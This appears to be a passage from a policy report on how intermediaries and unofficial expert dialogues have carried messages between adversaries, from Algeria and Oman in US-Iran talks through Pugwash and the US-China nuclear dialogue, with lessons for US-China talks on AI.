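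Algeria's ambassadors to Tehran and Washington and the head of its central bank carried papers between the two capitals, explained them and helped to shape them, although a State Department spokesman insisted that Algeria was an intermediary, "not mediator or adviser". Feldman and a colleague had drafted a 25-page agreement on American financial claims against Iran. The chief US negotiator, Warren Christopher, thought the Algerians could not work with a document that long, so the Americans cut it to about eight pages. The Algerians thought eight pages of legal language was still too much for the Iranians, and the final text ran to three and a half pages.

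In January Christopher moved his team to Algiers, where the Algerians worked with the Americans and the Iranians separately. The result was two declarations by Algeria, which each government accepted, so they never had to negotiate face to face. Because neither trusted the other to go first, they agreed that the Bank of England would certify that it held $7.955 billion of Iranian assets, Iran would then release the hostages, and Iran would get its money only once the hostages had left Iranian airspace. The hostages flew out on 20 January 1981, about eleven weeks after Algeria's note.

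Direct talks were not an option, because Iran refused them and President Carter had broken off relations in April. Feldman credits much of Iran's change of mind to the American asset freeze and trade embargo. Algeria continued to defend the deal afterwards. According to a note to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Algeria*, Algeria demanded an explanation when a State Department spokesman said that the new Reagan administration would study the agreements before committing to them. The administration approved the accords in February.

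### Oman, 2012 to 2013

Iranian and American officials disagree about who asked for the Omani channel. Ali Akbar Salehi, then Iran's foreign minister, said that it began with American messages that Omani officials delivered, including a handwritten note that he did not take seriously at first (Esfandiari, 2015, *Senior Iranian Official Reveals Details About Secret Talks With U.S*). He also recalled the Americans saying at the first session, "We thought Oman was joking". William Burns, who led the American side, wrote in his memoir that Iran suggested a meeting through Oman in 2012, according to ArcaMax's *Oman serves as a crucial back channel between Iran and the US*. LobeLog's *Omani Sultan Enabled Fruitful US Diplomacy with Iran* gives a third version, in which Senator John Kerry asked Sultan Qaboos in December 2011 to host higher-level meetings.

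Several approaches may have overlapped. Omani officials may also have told each government that the other was keener than it was. That is a guess, but a host who wants a meeting has an obvious reason to do this.

Oman had earned credibility as an intermediary through a smaller negotiation. After Iran arrested three American hikers in 2009, an Omani envoy, Salem al-Ismaily, negotiated their release over the next two years, according to a column reprinted in Jewish World Review. Even so, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton considered the channel a "long shot" in January 2011.

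The Omanis carried notes, lent the visitors a seaside villa and kept the meetings quiet. When Burns arrived in March 2013, the head of Omani intelligence briefly welcomed both delegations and left the room. The interim nuclear agreement came in November 2013, about sixteen months after officials first met in mid-2012. Domestic politics caused much of the delay. By Salehi's account, the Americans asked to wait until after their 2012 election, and the office of Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, then halted the talks until after Iran's presidential election in June 2013.

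Burns (2016), in *An Interview with Ambassador William J. Burns on Iranian-American Negotiations*, says that the Iranians he met before Hassan Rouhani's election had no authority to do more than explore. Jake Sullivan, who also took part in the talks, was more guarded about the election's importance at CSIS's *Online Event*, where he called Rouhani's victory "not irrelevant" but not decisive.

Oman's main contribution was a place where American and Iranian diplomats could talk in secret. They could already meet at the nuclear talks between Iran and six world powers, but the Iranians feared that a private conversation on the sidelines would become public, according to MPR News' *How the Iran deal happened* (2013). Burns thought that starting in public would have been extremely difficult, if not impossible.

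Oman did not always relay messages exactly. Salehi says that after the second meeting Qaboos wrote to Iran's president that the American representative had recognised Iran's right to enrich uranium, and sent Obama a copy. American officials later said publicly that they had recognised no such right. Either Salehi's account or the sultan's letter was too favourable to Iran.

### Switzerland as protecting power

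Switzerland's mandate in Iran is mostly to provide consular help to American citizens, and Pakistan does the same job for Iran in Washington. Because the arrangement is permanent, the United States and Iran don't have to find and agree on a go-between when a crisis comes.

On 3 January 2020 an American drone strike in Baghdad killed Qassem Soleimani, the commander of Iran's foreign military operations. A Swiss diplomat delivered an American message to the Iranian government that day and collected a reply in the evening. The Wall Street Journal reported a week later that the message had reached the Swiss embassy by encrypted fax and had urged Iran not to escalate. On 8 January Iran fired missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, then sent word through the Swiss that its retaliation was over. More than a hundred Americans suffered brain injuries but none died, and Trump did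 not strike back.

The Swiss probably deserve some credit, since the two governments had no private line of their own. But Iran had also warned the Iraqi government shortly before the missiles landed, and both sides seem to have wanted to stop there. A reassurance that reaches a foreign minister also may not reach the people operating the weapons. Despite the messages, an Iranian air defence crew on alert for an American response shot down a Ukrainian airliner hours after the missile attack, killing all 176 people on board.

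A permanent relay can also go missing. Switzerland temporarily closed its embassy in Tehran in June 2025, while Israel and Iran were at war.

### The US-Iran conflict of 2025 and 2026

Diplomacy before that war had run largely through Arab states. An Emirati envoy delivered a letter from Trump to Khamenei in March 2025, and Oman then mediated five rounds of nuclear talks. Israel attacked Iran two days before the planned sixth round. The United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, Iran fired at an American base in Qatar, and Qatar helped arrange a ceasefire.

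On 6 February 2026, Oman again passed messages between American and Iranian delegations in Muscat. In its announcement, quoted in Gulf Today's *Oman mediates indirect US-Iran talks over Tehran's nuclear programme* (2026), Oman mentioned only preparing the conditions for further negotiations. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the results of consultations in the two capitals would go to his Omani counterpart, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

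The two sides disagreed about what the talks should cover. Washington wanted to include missiles and Iran's allied militias, while Araghchi said the subject was "solely nuclear", as Al-Monitor (2026) reported. Michigan Public's *Iran and US set for talks in Oman over nuclear program* (2026) cites an Al Jazeera report that Egypt, Turkey and Qatar had suggested a three-year halt to enrichment.

Another round took place in Geneva on 26 February. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing Khamenei and beginning 40 days of fighting. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that American officials said the talks had been sincere and that they had decided to strike only at the last minute. A critic in the same article predicted that foreign governments would hesitate to make real concessions to Washington. Oman was as experienced an intermediary as it had been in 2013,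 but this time war followed the talks.

Pakistan became the main go-between after a ceasefire on 8 April and hosted a summit in Islamabad. By early May, Iran was taking more than ten days to answer a proposal, and American negotiators suspected that the Revolutionary Guard, the military force that had gained the most power during the war, was overruling Iran's negotiators.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes how Nechirvan Barzani, president of Iraq's Kurdistan region, acted as an intermediary between the United States and Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Barzani had studied in Tehran and knew senior Guard officers. Around 10 May the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, called him. Four days later a Guard official brought an encrypted phone to his office. Barzani asked the Guard's commander, Ahmad Vahidi, whether he supported the negotiators. Vahidi said he did, and Barzani called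 Gabbard straight away.

Barzani had reached a man the other mediators could not. But he could not check the man's answer, and a commander who meant to sabotage the talks might have said the same thing. Washington then asked Barzani to host secret talks in Erbil. The Iranians feared that Israeli agents would kill their delegates there, and the meeting never took place.

The United States and Iran reached a memorandum, and their negotiators met in June at Bürgenstock, a Swiss resort, but the memorandum soon collapsed. Renewed clashes had suspended talks on it by late July, but Iran and the United States were still exchanging messages through Pakistan and Qatar, according to *Iran-US Messages Continue Via Pakistan, Qatar Mediators* (2026). CNA's *Mediator Pakistan says US-Iran talks ongoing as foes trade attacks* (2026) reports that three days later Pakistan said negotiations were continuing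 while the two sides attacked each other. Pakistan and Qatar were still carrying proposals in late November, according to Dunya News' *Iranian envoy confirms diplomatic contacts with US through Pakistan, Qatar* (2026).

Some regional sources told Axios that Pakistani officials were making the talks sound more hopeful than they were to create momentum. Kydd's model predicts this behavior from a mediator who mainly wants peace. Indirect contact was still politically useful. Babak Dorbeiki, a former Iranian official, told DW that Trump called the exchanges negotiations because he needed to show that pressure had worked, while Iran avoided the word.

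### Third-party states in European arms control

Individual stories cannot show whether outsiders generally help. Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, took a more systematic approach to a neighbouring question. He collected 19 agreements since 1918 that limited non-nuclear forces in Europe, from the treaty on Svalbard to the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine. He scored each as a success, a partial success or a failure, mainly according to how long it lasted and whether the parties later fought over the issue it covered. His dataset gives these totals:

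| | Success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party states involved | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| No third-party states involved | 1 | 6 | 3 |

Minsk is the one failure in the top row. Lippert suggests that a party has more to lose by breaking an agreement when doing so also offends an outsider, and that third parties can hold information and settle disputes.

Lippert himself says that this striking pattern cannot establish causation, since governments may invite outsiders into agreements that they already intend to keep. Three of the eight successes concerned demilitarised places (Svalbard, the Åland Islands and the Turkish Straits), and Lippert notes that these agreements were not primarily between rivals. Without them, five of the six agreements with third parties still succeeded, compared with one of the ten without. Some of the scoring is also debatable. The 1999 Kosovo agreement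 counts as having third-party involvement, although NATO, which enforced it, had just bombed one of the signatories for eleven weeks. The agreements for Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2015 had very similar designs, yet only Ukraine's ended in another war.

Lippert's study also offers little evidence about messengers. The third parties he studied signed agreements or helped to carry them out, so his result applies to what an outsider might do after Washington and Beijing have agreed on something. He excluded most nuclear treaties partly because an agreement between only two countries has little need for an outside body, and a US-China agreement on AI would also have only two parties.

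### What the successful carriers shared

The Tehran hostage crisis offers the best comparison because the dispute stayed the same while the go-betweens changed. Kurt Waldheim failed despite having the standing of the United Nations, and Algeria succeeded after Khomeini had decided to bargain. China was already looking for a way to reach the Americans when Pakistan carried its messages, and the Omani talks sped up once Tehran had sent negotiators with authority to make agreements. Algeria, Pakistan and Oman each gave leaders a way to pursue talks they already wanted.

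The record only partly supports the view, often expressed by diplomats, that a good messenger repeats words exactly. Zhou's December 1970 message reached Washington with comments by Yahya attached, the Algerians had American drafts shortened, and Qaboos put an American position into his own words. It mattered more that the senders could find out what the carrier had done. Yahya's comments were separate from Zhou's text, and the Americans saw each new draft of the claims agreement. Washington had no such check on what Pakistani officials told it about Iran's mood in 2026.

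The Algerian envoys also concluded that a single chief intermediary should take charge, according to a journalist who travelled with them and wrote about it for the Stimson Center. That approach suits the negotiation of a detailed agreement. When first trying to reach Beijing, however, Nixon and Kissinger did better by trying several intermediaries at once, since they could not know which one Beijing would answer.

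### Two countries that can telephone each other

The United States and China have embassies, telephone lines between their governments and meetings between their leaders, so they do not need a neutral ambassador merely to deliver a letter. The older relays would also have been far too slow for an urgent warning.

| Carrier | Message | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | White House reply to Zhou, December 1970 | 20 days to reach Beijing |
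| Pakistan | Zhou's answer, April 1971 | 6 days to reach Washington |
| Algeria | American proposals, November 1980 | About 16 days until Iran's questions reached Washington |
| Iraqi Kurdistan | American question to the Revolutionary Guard, May 2026 | About 4 days to get an answer |
| Switzerland | American message after Soleimani's death, January 2020 | Same day, including Iran's reply |

Only the Swiss relay was nearly fast enough for a spreading AI failure, and it depended on an office that already had staff and encrypted equipment. Setting up a similar relay between Washington and Beijing would take about as much work as staffing the incident channel they have already agreed to open, and would add another point of failure. A neutral diplomat might help if one government had publicly refused to take the other's calls and needed a way to listen without appearing to give in.

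The older cases are more useful for slower work. Nixon had the Warsaw talks and Obama had the six-power talks, but both used other channels because the official forum was too visible or involved too many people. The US-China AI dialogue has a similar weakness because it has so far followed summits and trade meetings that attract the world's press. A third country could host private talks where specialists from both governments work out what counts as an AI incident. The specialists could also meet privately in the US or China, but they might find a trip to a third country easier to explain at home.

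Intermediaries are less useful here for finding out who really speaks for a government, as Barzani tried to do. Beijing might reasonably wonder whether Trump, who criticises regulation in public, backs Bessent's plans for AI safeguards. But Xi can ask Trump directly, and expects to see him again this month.

Algeria's arrangement with the Bank of England may be the most transferable idea. It let two governments exchange things of value when neither would go first. Washington and Beijing could each deposit an account of a serious AI failure with a third party, which would release both at the same time. An embassy or a telephone line cannot do that. The third party would have to keep both secrets, though, and would probably want something in return. Yahya's reward was American restraint while his army crushed East Pakistan. A state that held AI secrets for both powers might ask for advanced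 chips.

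## How expert talks reach decision-makers

Unlike Yahya Khan and the Sultan of Oman, a physicist back from a three-day conference usually cannot get a message to a head of government. What the physicist learned has to reach decision-makers through briefings, papers, friendships and job changes, and much of it gets lost on the way.

### From the conference to the ministry

In *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy*, Kaye (2005) studied security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia and described three stages through which ideas from such talks become policy. First, a small group of well-connected people learn new ideas and hear how the other side sees the threats it faces. Next, they adapt the ideas to conditions at home and look for wider support. Finally, an official with the power to make an idea policy adopts it. Kaye calls this official a mentor. Few dialogues reach the third stage, partly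 because a mentor will only take up an idea that is already politically useful.

Organisers face a trade-off when choosing whom to invite. People close to government can reach a minister, but they tend to repeat the official line for fear of trouble at home. Independent scholars speak more freely, but officials often don't listen to them. Sometimes the government makes the choice itself. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) discusses how Beijing controlled the Chinese scientists who attended the Pugwash Conferences, a series of meetings on nuclear weapons whose rules required everyone to attend as an individual.

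After a meeting, participants brief people at home. One Jordanian told Kaye that he had briefed as many as fifty officials. *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, by Founders Pledge, says governments expect this. It quotes an American official in talks on AI and biology who did not mind if the Chinese side reported "directly through their intelligence". Founders Pledge advises donors and has supported several US-China dialogues, so it has a stake in the format.

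Written work can reach further than a briefing. The Neemrana group of Indians and Pakistanis gave both governments a paper on options for Kashmir. A Jordanian who wrote a joint study with an Israeli believed that it had influenced the security section of their countries' peace treaty. The most direct route is for a participant to take office. I. K. Gujral joined unofficial talks between India and Bangladesh, then became India's foreign minister and later prime minister. A Bangladeshi participant became finance minister. Kaye attributes much of the talks' influence on the treaty that settled a dispute over the Ganges waters to those moves, but notes that such direct influence is rare.

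### What the talks are supposed to do

Founders Pledge lists seven ways in which unofficial talks might reduce danger:

- They give each side better information about the other's abilities and intentions.
- They let specialists work through technical problems for which officials have no time.
- They train experts whom governments can later hire or consult.
- They support official negotiations.
- They keep contacts alive when governments change.
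- They draw officials' attention to a neglected subject.
- They provide a line that people can use in a crisis.

The most developed theory is that expert talks give governments information about the other side. A delegate's assurance proves little by itself, but intelligence analysts can compare it with satellite images or with what other delegates said elsewhere. They can also learn from who attended and whom the others deferred to. Founders Pledge suggests that such contact might have helped in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union built a huge secret biological weapons programme after the United States had renounced its own. Ken Alibek, who defected from the programme, wrote that the Soviets took continuing American defensive research as a sign of hidden offensive work. More visits by scientists might have corrected that belief, but people who already suspect deception can dismiss a friendly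 visit as part of it.

Many organisers also believe that meeting an adversary reduces hostility. A 2006 meta-analysis of contact between social groups found an average correlation of −0.215 between contact and prejudice, so contact accounts for less than 5% of the variation in prejudice. Founders Pledge chose not to rely on this research because it is unclear how one delegate's warmer feelings would change a state's policy.

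### The argument against missile defence

The Pugwash Conferences are the standard example of expert talks that changed policy. They began in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, where the businessman Cyrus Eaton had a lodge and paid for the first meeting. Soviet and American scientists then had almost no other place to discuss nuclear policy together. The conferences were cheap, and the American group had an income of about $21,000 in 1964, according to Karnofsky's *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (2019).

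By the early 1960s both superpowers were developing anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Several American scientists had concluded that these defenses were dangerous, because each country deterred the other by being able to retaliate. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose two rival countries each have 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 70% of the other's. The country attacked could retaliate with its remaining 300. One country believes 200 hits would be enough to deter an attack, so it feels safe. Then its rival deploys 200 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead, and only 100 of the 300 would get through. To be sure of 200 hits again, the first country needs 400 surviving warheads, which means building about 330 more. Its rival sees the new warheads and responds.

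The shield also increases the advantage of firing first. The 200 interceptors would stop only a fifth of an attack by all 1,000 warheads, but two-thirds of a retaliation by the 300 that survived a first strike. In a crisis, each government would know this about its own shield and fear that the other was making the same calculation.

The scientists also argued that cheap countermeasures would defeat the interceptors. The danger would still remain, because a cautious government could not count on the interceptors failing and would build the extra warheads anyway.

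### How the argument reached Moscow

Soviet military planners at the time wanted to be able to strike first if an American attack looked imminent. The idea of deliberately leaving the enemy able to retaliate was foreign to them, and Evangelista and colleagues point out that Soviet scientists at Pugwash also did not accept it at first.

The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year. Two American scientists who saw him both times credited the change to informal meetings held in between. According to Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics*, two senior Soviet scientists helped to persuade their government after talks in 1964, in which the Americans also proposed a treaty. They were Lev Artsimovich, who led Soviet research on nuclear fusion, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Much of the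 persuasion took place outside the main conferences, including in a smaller offshoot, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group.

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, gives the fullest account of what happened next in *Unarmed Forces*, which draws on Soviet archives. He shows that Pugwash scientists knew the people who decided arms control policy, including the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. The leadership also took an interest in the meetings. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist supported limits on missile defence while a Soviet military official opposed them, and the disagreement came to the leaders' attention. That December, Soviet officials attended a session of the study group.

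Almost no record survives of a scientist making the case directly to a Soviet leader. The best document is a report that Millionshchikov drafted for the Academy in September 1972, which Evangelista quotes in the slides *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023). Millionshchikov wrote that Pugwash participants could "unofficially inform those government bodies which deal with these problems". He credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the superpowers had signed in May. But he was trying to justify continued state support for Pugwash, so he had good reason to overstate its influence.

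A few months after President Reagan proposed a new missile shield in 1983, a group of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists. Von Hippel (2013), who chaired the federation, recalls that the letter writers gave American physicists much of the credit for persuading leading Soviet scientists in the late 1960s that missile defences would not work and would do harm. The letter supports the claim that those leading scientists changed their minds, but it is weaker evidence about the government.

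### Six claims, tested on the treaty

The 1972 treaty limited each country to two missile defence sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, and a 1974 amendment reduced this to one. The treaty therefore ruled out a nationwide defence, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Supporters of Track II make six claims that can be tested against this case.

| Claim | Support from this case |
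|---|---|
| Talks produce new policy ideas | None |
| Talks change participants' minds | Strong |
| Participants would not have changed their minds otherwise | Fairly weak |
| Participants change their governments' policies | Weak |
| Talks spread information and build trust | None for government information, strong for trust among scientists |
| Talks improve policy by finding solutions both sides can accept | Weak |

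The Americans had worked out the argument at home, so Pugwash spread the idea but did not produce it. A better candidate for an idea that Pugwash produced is the "black box", a sealed set of instruments that would record earth tremors and reveal nuclear tests. British Pugwash (2025) traces the black box to a 1962 meeting of American and Soviet scientists and says the meeting influenced the 1963 test ban treaty. But that treaty still allowed underground tests, which are the ones the boxes would have monitored.

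Some Soviet citizens turned against missile defence by reading American publications, without attending Pugwash, but they seem to have been unusually independent thinkers. Those publications mostly discussed American interests, whereas a visiting physicist could explain why limits would suit Moscow, answer objections and try again at the next meeting. Pugwash probably changed minds that reading would have changed later or not at all.

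The scientists came to trust each other, although the Soviet delegates had to satisfy their government as well as their colleagues. There is no sign that this trust spread to officials, or that either government used Pugwash to reveal its plans for missile defence.

The treaty also achieved less than its reputation suggests. It improved relations and made later agreements easier, but the Soviet arsenal continued to grow quickly after 1972. The treaty mostly banned full national missile defenses, which neither country was close to building.

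### Whether the treaty would have come anyway

Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. They wanted an arms control agreement with Washington, and they could hear the argument about stability from American officials during the formal negotiations. In his slides, Evangelista also lists the cost of the arms race, memories of the Second World War and the rough equality of the two arsenals. On the American side, *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's supporters made it serve disarmament, stability and American advantage at once. People who disagreed about the purpose of arms control could therefore all support it.

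Whether the scientists' advice mattered depends on what Soviet leaders believed about their own technology. If they thought missile defence might soon work, giving it up was a real sacrifice, and the scientists' warnings could have been decisive, which is Evangelista's view. If failed projects had already convinced them that it would not work, they gave up little by signing the treaty and may have done so without any scientists' advice. The surviving evidence does not settle the question. Even in the second case, Pugwash might deserve some credit, since the American physicists had also argued that the shield would fail, though Soviet engineers could have learned that from their own tests.

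Advice alone was not enough to produce the treaty, which also took years of official negotiation and a back channel between Kissinger and Dobrynin. Pugwash probably made Soviet agreement somewhat more likely, when the leadership was already inclined to agree.

Another objection is that people study Pugwash because it seems to have worked. A single famous success can show how a dialogue can influence decision-makers and roughly how much it might achieve, but not how often dialogues achieve anything. The best case may still matter most to a donor if a few large successes account for nearly all the good that dialogues do. Karnofsky, writing for a foundation, thought the Pugwash case looked impressive but acknowledged that he had not reviewed detailed evidence of its impact.

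Pugwash also had advantages that are hard to reproduce. Soviet leaders gave scientists unusual access, and private contact between Americans and Soviets was so rare that each meeting mattered. Evangelista notes that Americans and Chinese have far more contact, so a meeting of arms control scientists is less special. He leaves open whether Chinese scientists have similar access to their leaders.

### The 1986 seismic project

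In 1986 a private American group tried out part of an agreement that the American and Soviet governments had not made. For decades, efforts to ban all nuclear tests had failed mainly because Washington doubted that it could detect small underground explosions in the Soviet Union. The new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, suspended Soviet tests in July 1985 and said that verification would not be an obstacle. The Reagan administration opposed a ban.

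The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that American and Soviet scientists run monitoring stations near each other's nuclear test sites. Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, describes how quickly the project began. He presented the plan in Moscow on 22 May 1986. By 28 May Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy, had obtained his government's approval and signed. NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks, and the first station opened in Kazakhstan on 9 July. Two more followed by the end of August, and all three were about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site.

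On the day the first station opened, the Communist Party's Central Committee formally backed the project. Its *CPSU CC Resolution P20/42* (1986) put Velikhov in charge, instructed the Foreign Ministry to tell Washington, and ordered the party's propaganda department to arrange newspaper and television coverage. One of the American scientists told a reporter that he had "a strong suspicion" of motives other than science but still expected valuable experiments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists*.

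The stations addressed Washington's accusation that Moscow had tested bombs above the 150-kiloton limit in an earlier treaty. Washington based the accusation on how strongly distant instruments shook. But the rock deep under Kazakhstan weakens seismic waves less than the rock under Nevada, so a bomb exploded in Kazakhstan looks bigger from far away than one of the same size exploded in Nevada. Instruments near the Soviet site could record American explosions, whose true size Washington knew, and measure how much the waves had weakened on the way. Scientists could then apply the same correction to Soviet tests. Cochran reported that early results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

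Both governments limited the project. After Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, a military officer flew to each station before every test to have the instruments sealed, and the stations were out of action about half the time. Cochran argued that this mattered less than it seemed, because the aim was to detect secret tests and NRDC was now receiving advance notice of the announced ones. The Reagan administration refused to let Soviet seismologists visit the Nevada stations unless they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of its preferred measuring method. The Soviet government refused, so the Americans met their Soviet colleagues in California and chose the sites from slides, maps and rock samples.

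Gorbachev had already offered verification, so the project gave him a way to show that he meant it rather than changing his mind. Letting foreigners install instruments near a nuclear test site is harder to fake than a promise, even if an officer can switch them off. Evangelista counts Soviet acceptance of intrusive inspections among the successes or partial successes of the wider movement of scientists and activists. Jeffrey Hughes, the interviewer in Columbia University's *Thomas C. Cochran Oral History* (2026), also treats Cochran's early work with the Soviets as a basis for a later deal that turned 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into reactor fuel. The project had much less influence on the Reagan administration, which did not want the test ban that the project was meant to make possible.

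### Why success is hard to measure

The effect of major expert dialogues between great powers is hard to measure because there have been few of them, and no one can know how the 1960s would have gone without Pugwash. Comparing many smaller dialogues can also mislead, because people tend to hold them when relations already allow it, and those relations may explain any progress that follows.

Another invented example shows how misleading this can be. Of 100 disputes, 50 are easing and 50 are frozen. The chance of an agreement is 40% in the easing disputes and 10% in the frozen ones, with or without unofficial talks. Organisers hold talks in 40 of the easing disputes and 10 of the frozen ones. Disputes with talks then produce 17 agreements out of 50, and disputes without them produce 8 out of 50, so the talks appear to more than double the chance of an agreement.

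*Bridging Divides* (Allen, Badr and colleagues, 2013) describes the largest dataset on Track II, or unofficial, talks, which the political scientist Tobias Böhmelt used to study 345 instances in 70 conflicts. Böhmelt found that official and unofficial efforts succeeded more often together than either did alone. Unofficial talks may well help officials, but governments that are willing to negotiate are also more likely to tolerate unofficial meetings, so the finding doesn't establish how much the talks themselves contributed.

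### What evaluations have found

Allen and colleagues interviewed 80 organisers and participants for their study of the Middle East. Their best evidence comes from comparing proposals published by people who had taken part in US-Iran dialogues with the interim nuclear agreement of November 2013. The proposals included limiting enrichment to between 3.5% and 5%, closer inspections and a trial period. The agreement set a limit of 5%, allowed daily inspections at two sites and ran for six months at a time. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, had taken part in such dialogues, as had Puneet Talwar, a White House official who joined both the official and the secret talks.

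The resemblance suggests that the dialogues may have influenced the terms, but negotiators might have reached the same terms without them. Several of the Americans in the dialogues were former senior officials with close ties to the Obama administration, so some of their proposals may have reflected what the government already thought.

Kaye found less influence on policy in the region. Many people had learned the vocabulary of arms control from the dialogues, and Egypt's foreign minister discussed a regional security system at the United Nations in 1997 after hearing about the idea from participants. But some meetings made things worse. After meeting a Syrian, one Israeli became convinced that the gap between them was unbridgeable. Israeli officials also suspected that Egypt had sponsored a nuclear dialogue to divide Israeli academics from their government.

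In *Evaluating Track II Approaches to Security Diplomacy in the Asia Pacific*, Simon (2001) studied a network of experts, organized in national committees, that prepared papers for the ASEAN Regional Forum, where governments discuss security. The forum adopted the network's definition of preventive diplomacy and several of its agreements on managing the oceans. But Simon found that experts with this access tended to limit themselves to ideas they thought governments would accept, and that national differences often outweighed scholarly objectivity.

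### Signs that an evaluator can check

An evaluator can look for evidence at several points between the meeting and the decision, though all of it can mislead.

| Sign | What to check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Changed views | Surveys of participants before, during and after the talks | Participants may give the answers that organisers want |
| Briefings | Which officials heard the results, when, and whether they asked for more | Officials may listen politely and do nothing |
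| Borrowed text | Whether terms from a dialogue paper appear in later official documents but not in earlier ones | Both may draw on the same source |
| Careers | Whether participants later join a government or a negotiating team | Organisers may have invited people who were already rising |
| Testimony | Whether negotiators credit the talks, especially those who never attended | Memories fade, and people are generous to old colleagues |

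Borrowed text is usually the easiest to verify because documents have dates. The definition that the ASEAN forum adopted is therefore stronger evidence than the Iranian case, since the forum took it from a body whose job was to supply such papers. Allen and colleagues also want funders to set aside part of each budget for independent evaluators, and organisers to state their goals more systematically. Organisers who do so before the talks begin cannot later claim credit for results they had not aimed for.

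The timing of an evaluation also matters. Joseph Rotblat, who led Pugwash for many years, described its early work in Peace Magazine's *The impact of Pugwash* as largely "a process of education" whose effects sometimes stayed invisible for a long time. An evaluator in 1965 would have found a few Soviet physicists with new opinions but no treaty. At that stage, the useful questions were whether those physicists had changed their minds and whether anyone in the Kremlin would listen to them.

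## Unofficial US-China talks on nuclear and military matters

American and Chinese experts have discussed nuclear weapons with each other since the late 1980s, so their talks are a closer precedent for talks on AI than Pugwash. In the most important series, which ran from 2004 to 2019, each side learned a good deal about how the other thinks. But the series did not lead to regular nuclear talks between the two governments, which was its American sponsors' main goal.

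### The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

Before that series began, American and Chinese nuclear weapons designers had tried direct talks. American laboratory scientists first visited China's weapons facilities in 1991, according to Wheeler's *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (2014), a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon. From 1994 to 1998, the directors of the main American weapons laboratories led delegations on formal exchanges, which Washington hoped would support arms control and limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

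The United States halted the programme in 1998 amid allegations of Chinese espionage. In May 1999 a House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox publicly accused China of stealing classified information on seven American warheads. Some visits evidently continued, because a group of American weapons scientists was in China when the Cox report came out, around the time American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Hu Side, who ran China's nuclear weapons organisation, gave a dinner for the visitors and opened it with a prepared speech attacking the report and the bombing. He reportedly told them, "You have seriously and probably permanently damaged the scientific and lab-to-lab exchanges."

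He was largely right. The Chinese weapons institutes said they would resume the exchanges only if the US government formally acknowledged that the earlier ones had been useful, which it had not done by 2011. But their scientists continued to meet Americans from the laboratories at other conferences.

Chinese experts later cited the episode when they disagreed with Americans about how trust develops. The Americans thought specialists should start with small joint projects, and that confidence would gradually spread up to their leaders. The Chinese replied that trust has to start with the leaders, because without their protection a joint project can end in a spying scandal. Joint work on AI could end the same way, because the people best able to explain how a model fails also know the secrets a rival would most like to steal. Washington has already accused Chinese companies of copying American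 models.

### How the nuclear dialogue worked

The China-US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue began in Beijing in April 2004 with 29 participants. A sister series in Hawaii followed in 2005. Roberts (2020) counts 22 meetings by 2019, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii, in *Taking Stock*, a collection of American and Chinese assessments from the US weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million on them, or roughly $230,000 a meeting.

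The Pacific Forum organised the dialogue for most of its history, together with the US Navy's postgraduate school. Its Chinese partners were two research organisations, one affiliated with the armed forces and the other with the Foreign Ministry. Everyone attended in a private capacity. The meetings were off the record, the organisers asked participants not to quote each other by name, and the two sides agreed on a short press release afterwards.

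Both governments nevertheless followed the talks closely. American officials spoke to the organisers beforehand about the timing, the subjects and the messages they wanted to send, and were briefed afterwards. Chinese participants said they held their own coordination meetings before they came.

More senior people attended over time, and some later meetings had more than 80 participants. The American side eventually included serving officials from three departments and retired four-star officers who had commanded US nuclear or Pacific forces. China sent generals, ambassadors and leading weapons scientists. Officers from the Second Artillery, the force that operates China's land-based nuclear missiles, stayed away at first. From about 2009 they sat against the back wall and rarely spoke, but later they moved to the table and presented papers.

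*On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) describes how the talks became more candid. Chinese delegates arrived at early meetings with prepared talking points. Regular participants took three to five years to trust each other enough to talk frankly in the corridors, and by the late 2000s Chinese delegates were disagreeing with one another in front of the Americans. Small groups and role-playing exercises helped participants speak more openly.

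All the main assessments come from people or organisations connected to the dialogue. Santoro helped organise it, and the agency that paid for the meetings also paid for his review with Gromoll. Roberts attended most of the meetings and briefly helped to run them. Wheeler's institute was an early organiser. Their criticisms are therefore probably more reliable than their praise.

### A shared vocabulary

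The two sides spent four or five years working out what each meant by basic terms. Chinese participants associated "deterrence" with blackmail, so they looked alarmed when an American spoke of strengthening it. "Strategic stability" was even harder to agree on. The Americans meant a situation in which neither country has a reason to strike first in a crisis or to start an arms race. The Chinese meant the whole relationship between the two powers, including American acceptance of China's rise, and some of them suspected that the phrase was a polite way of asking China to stay weak.

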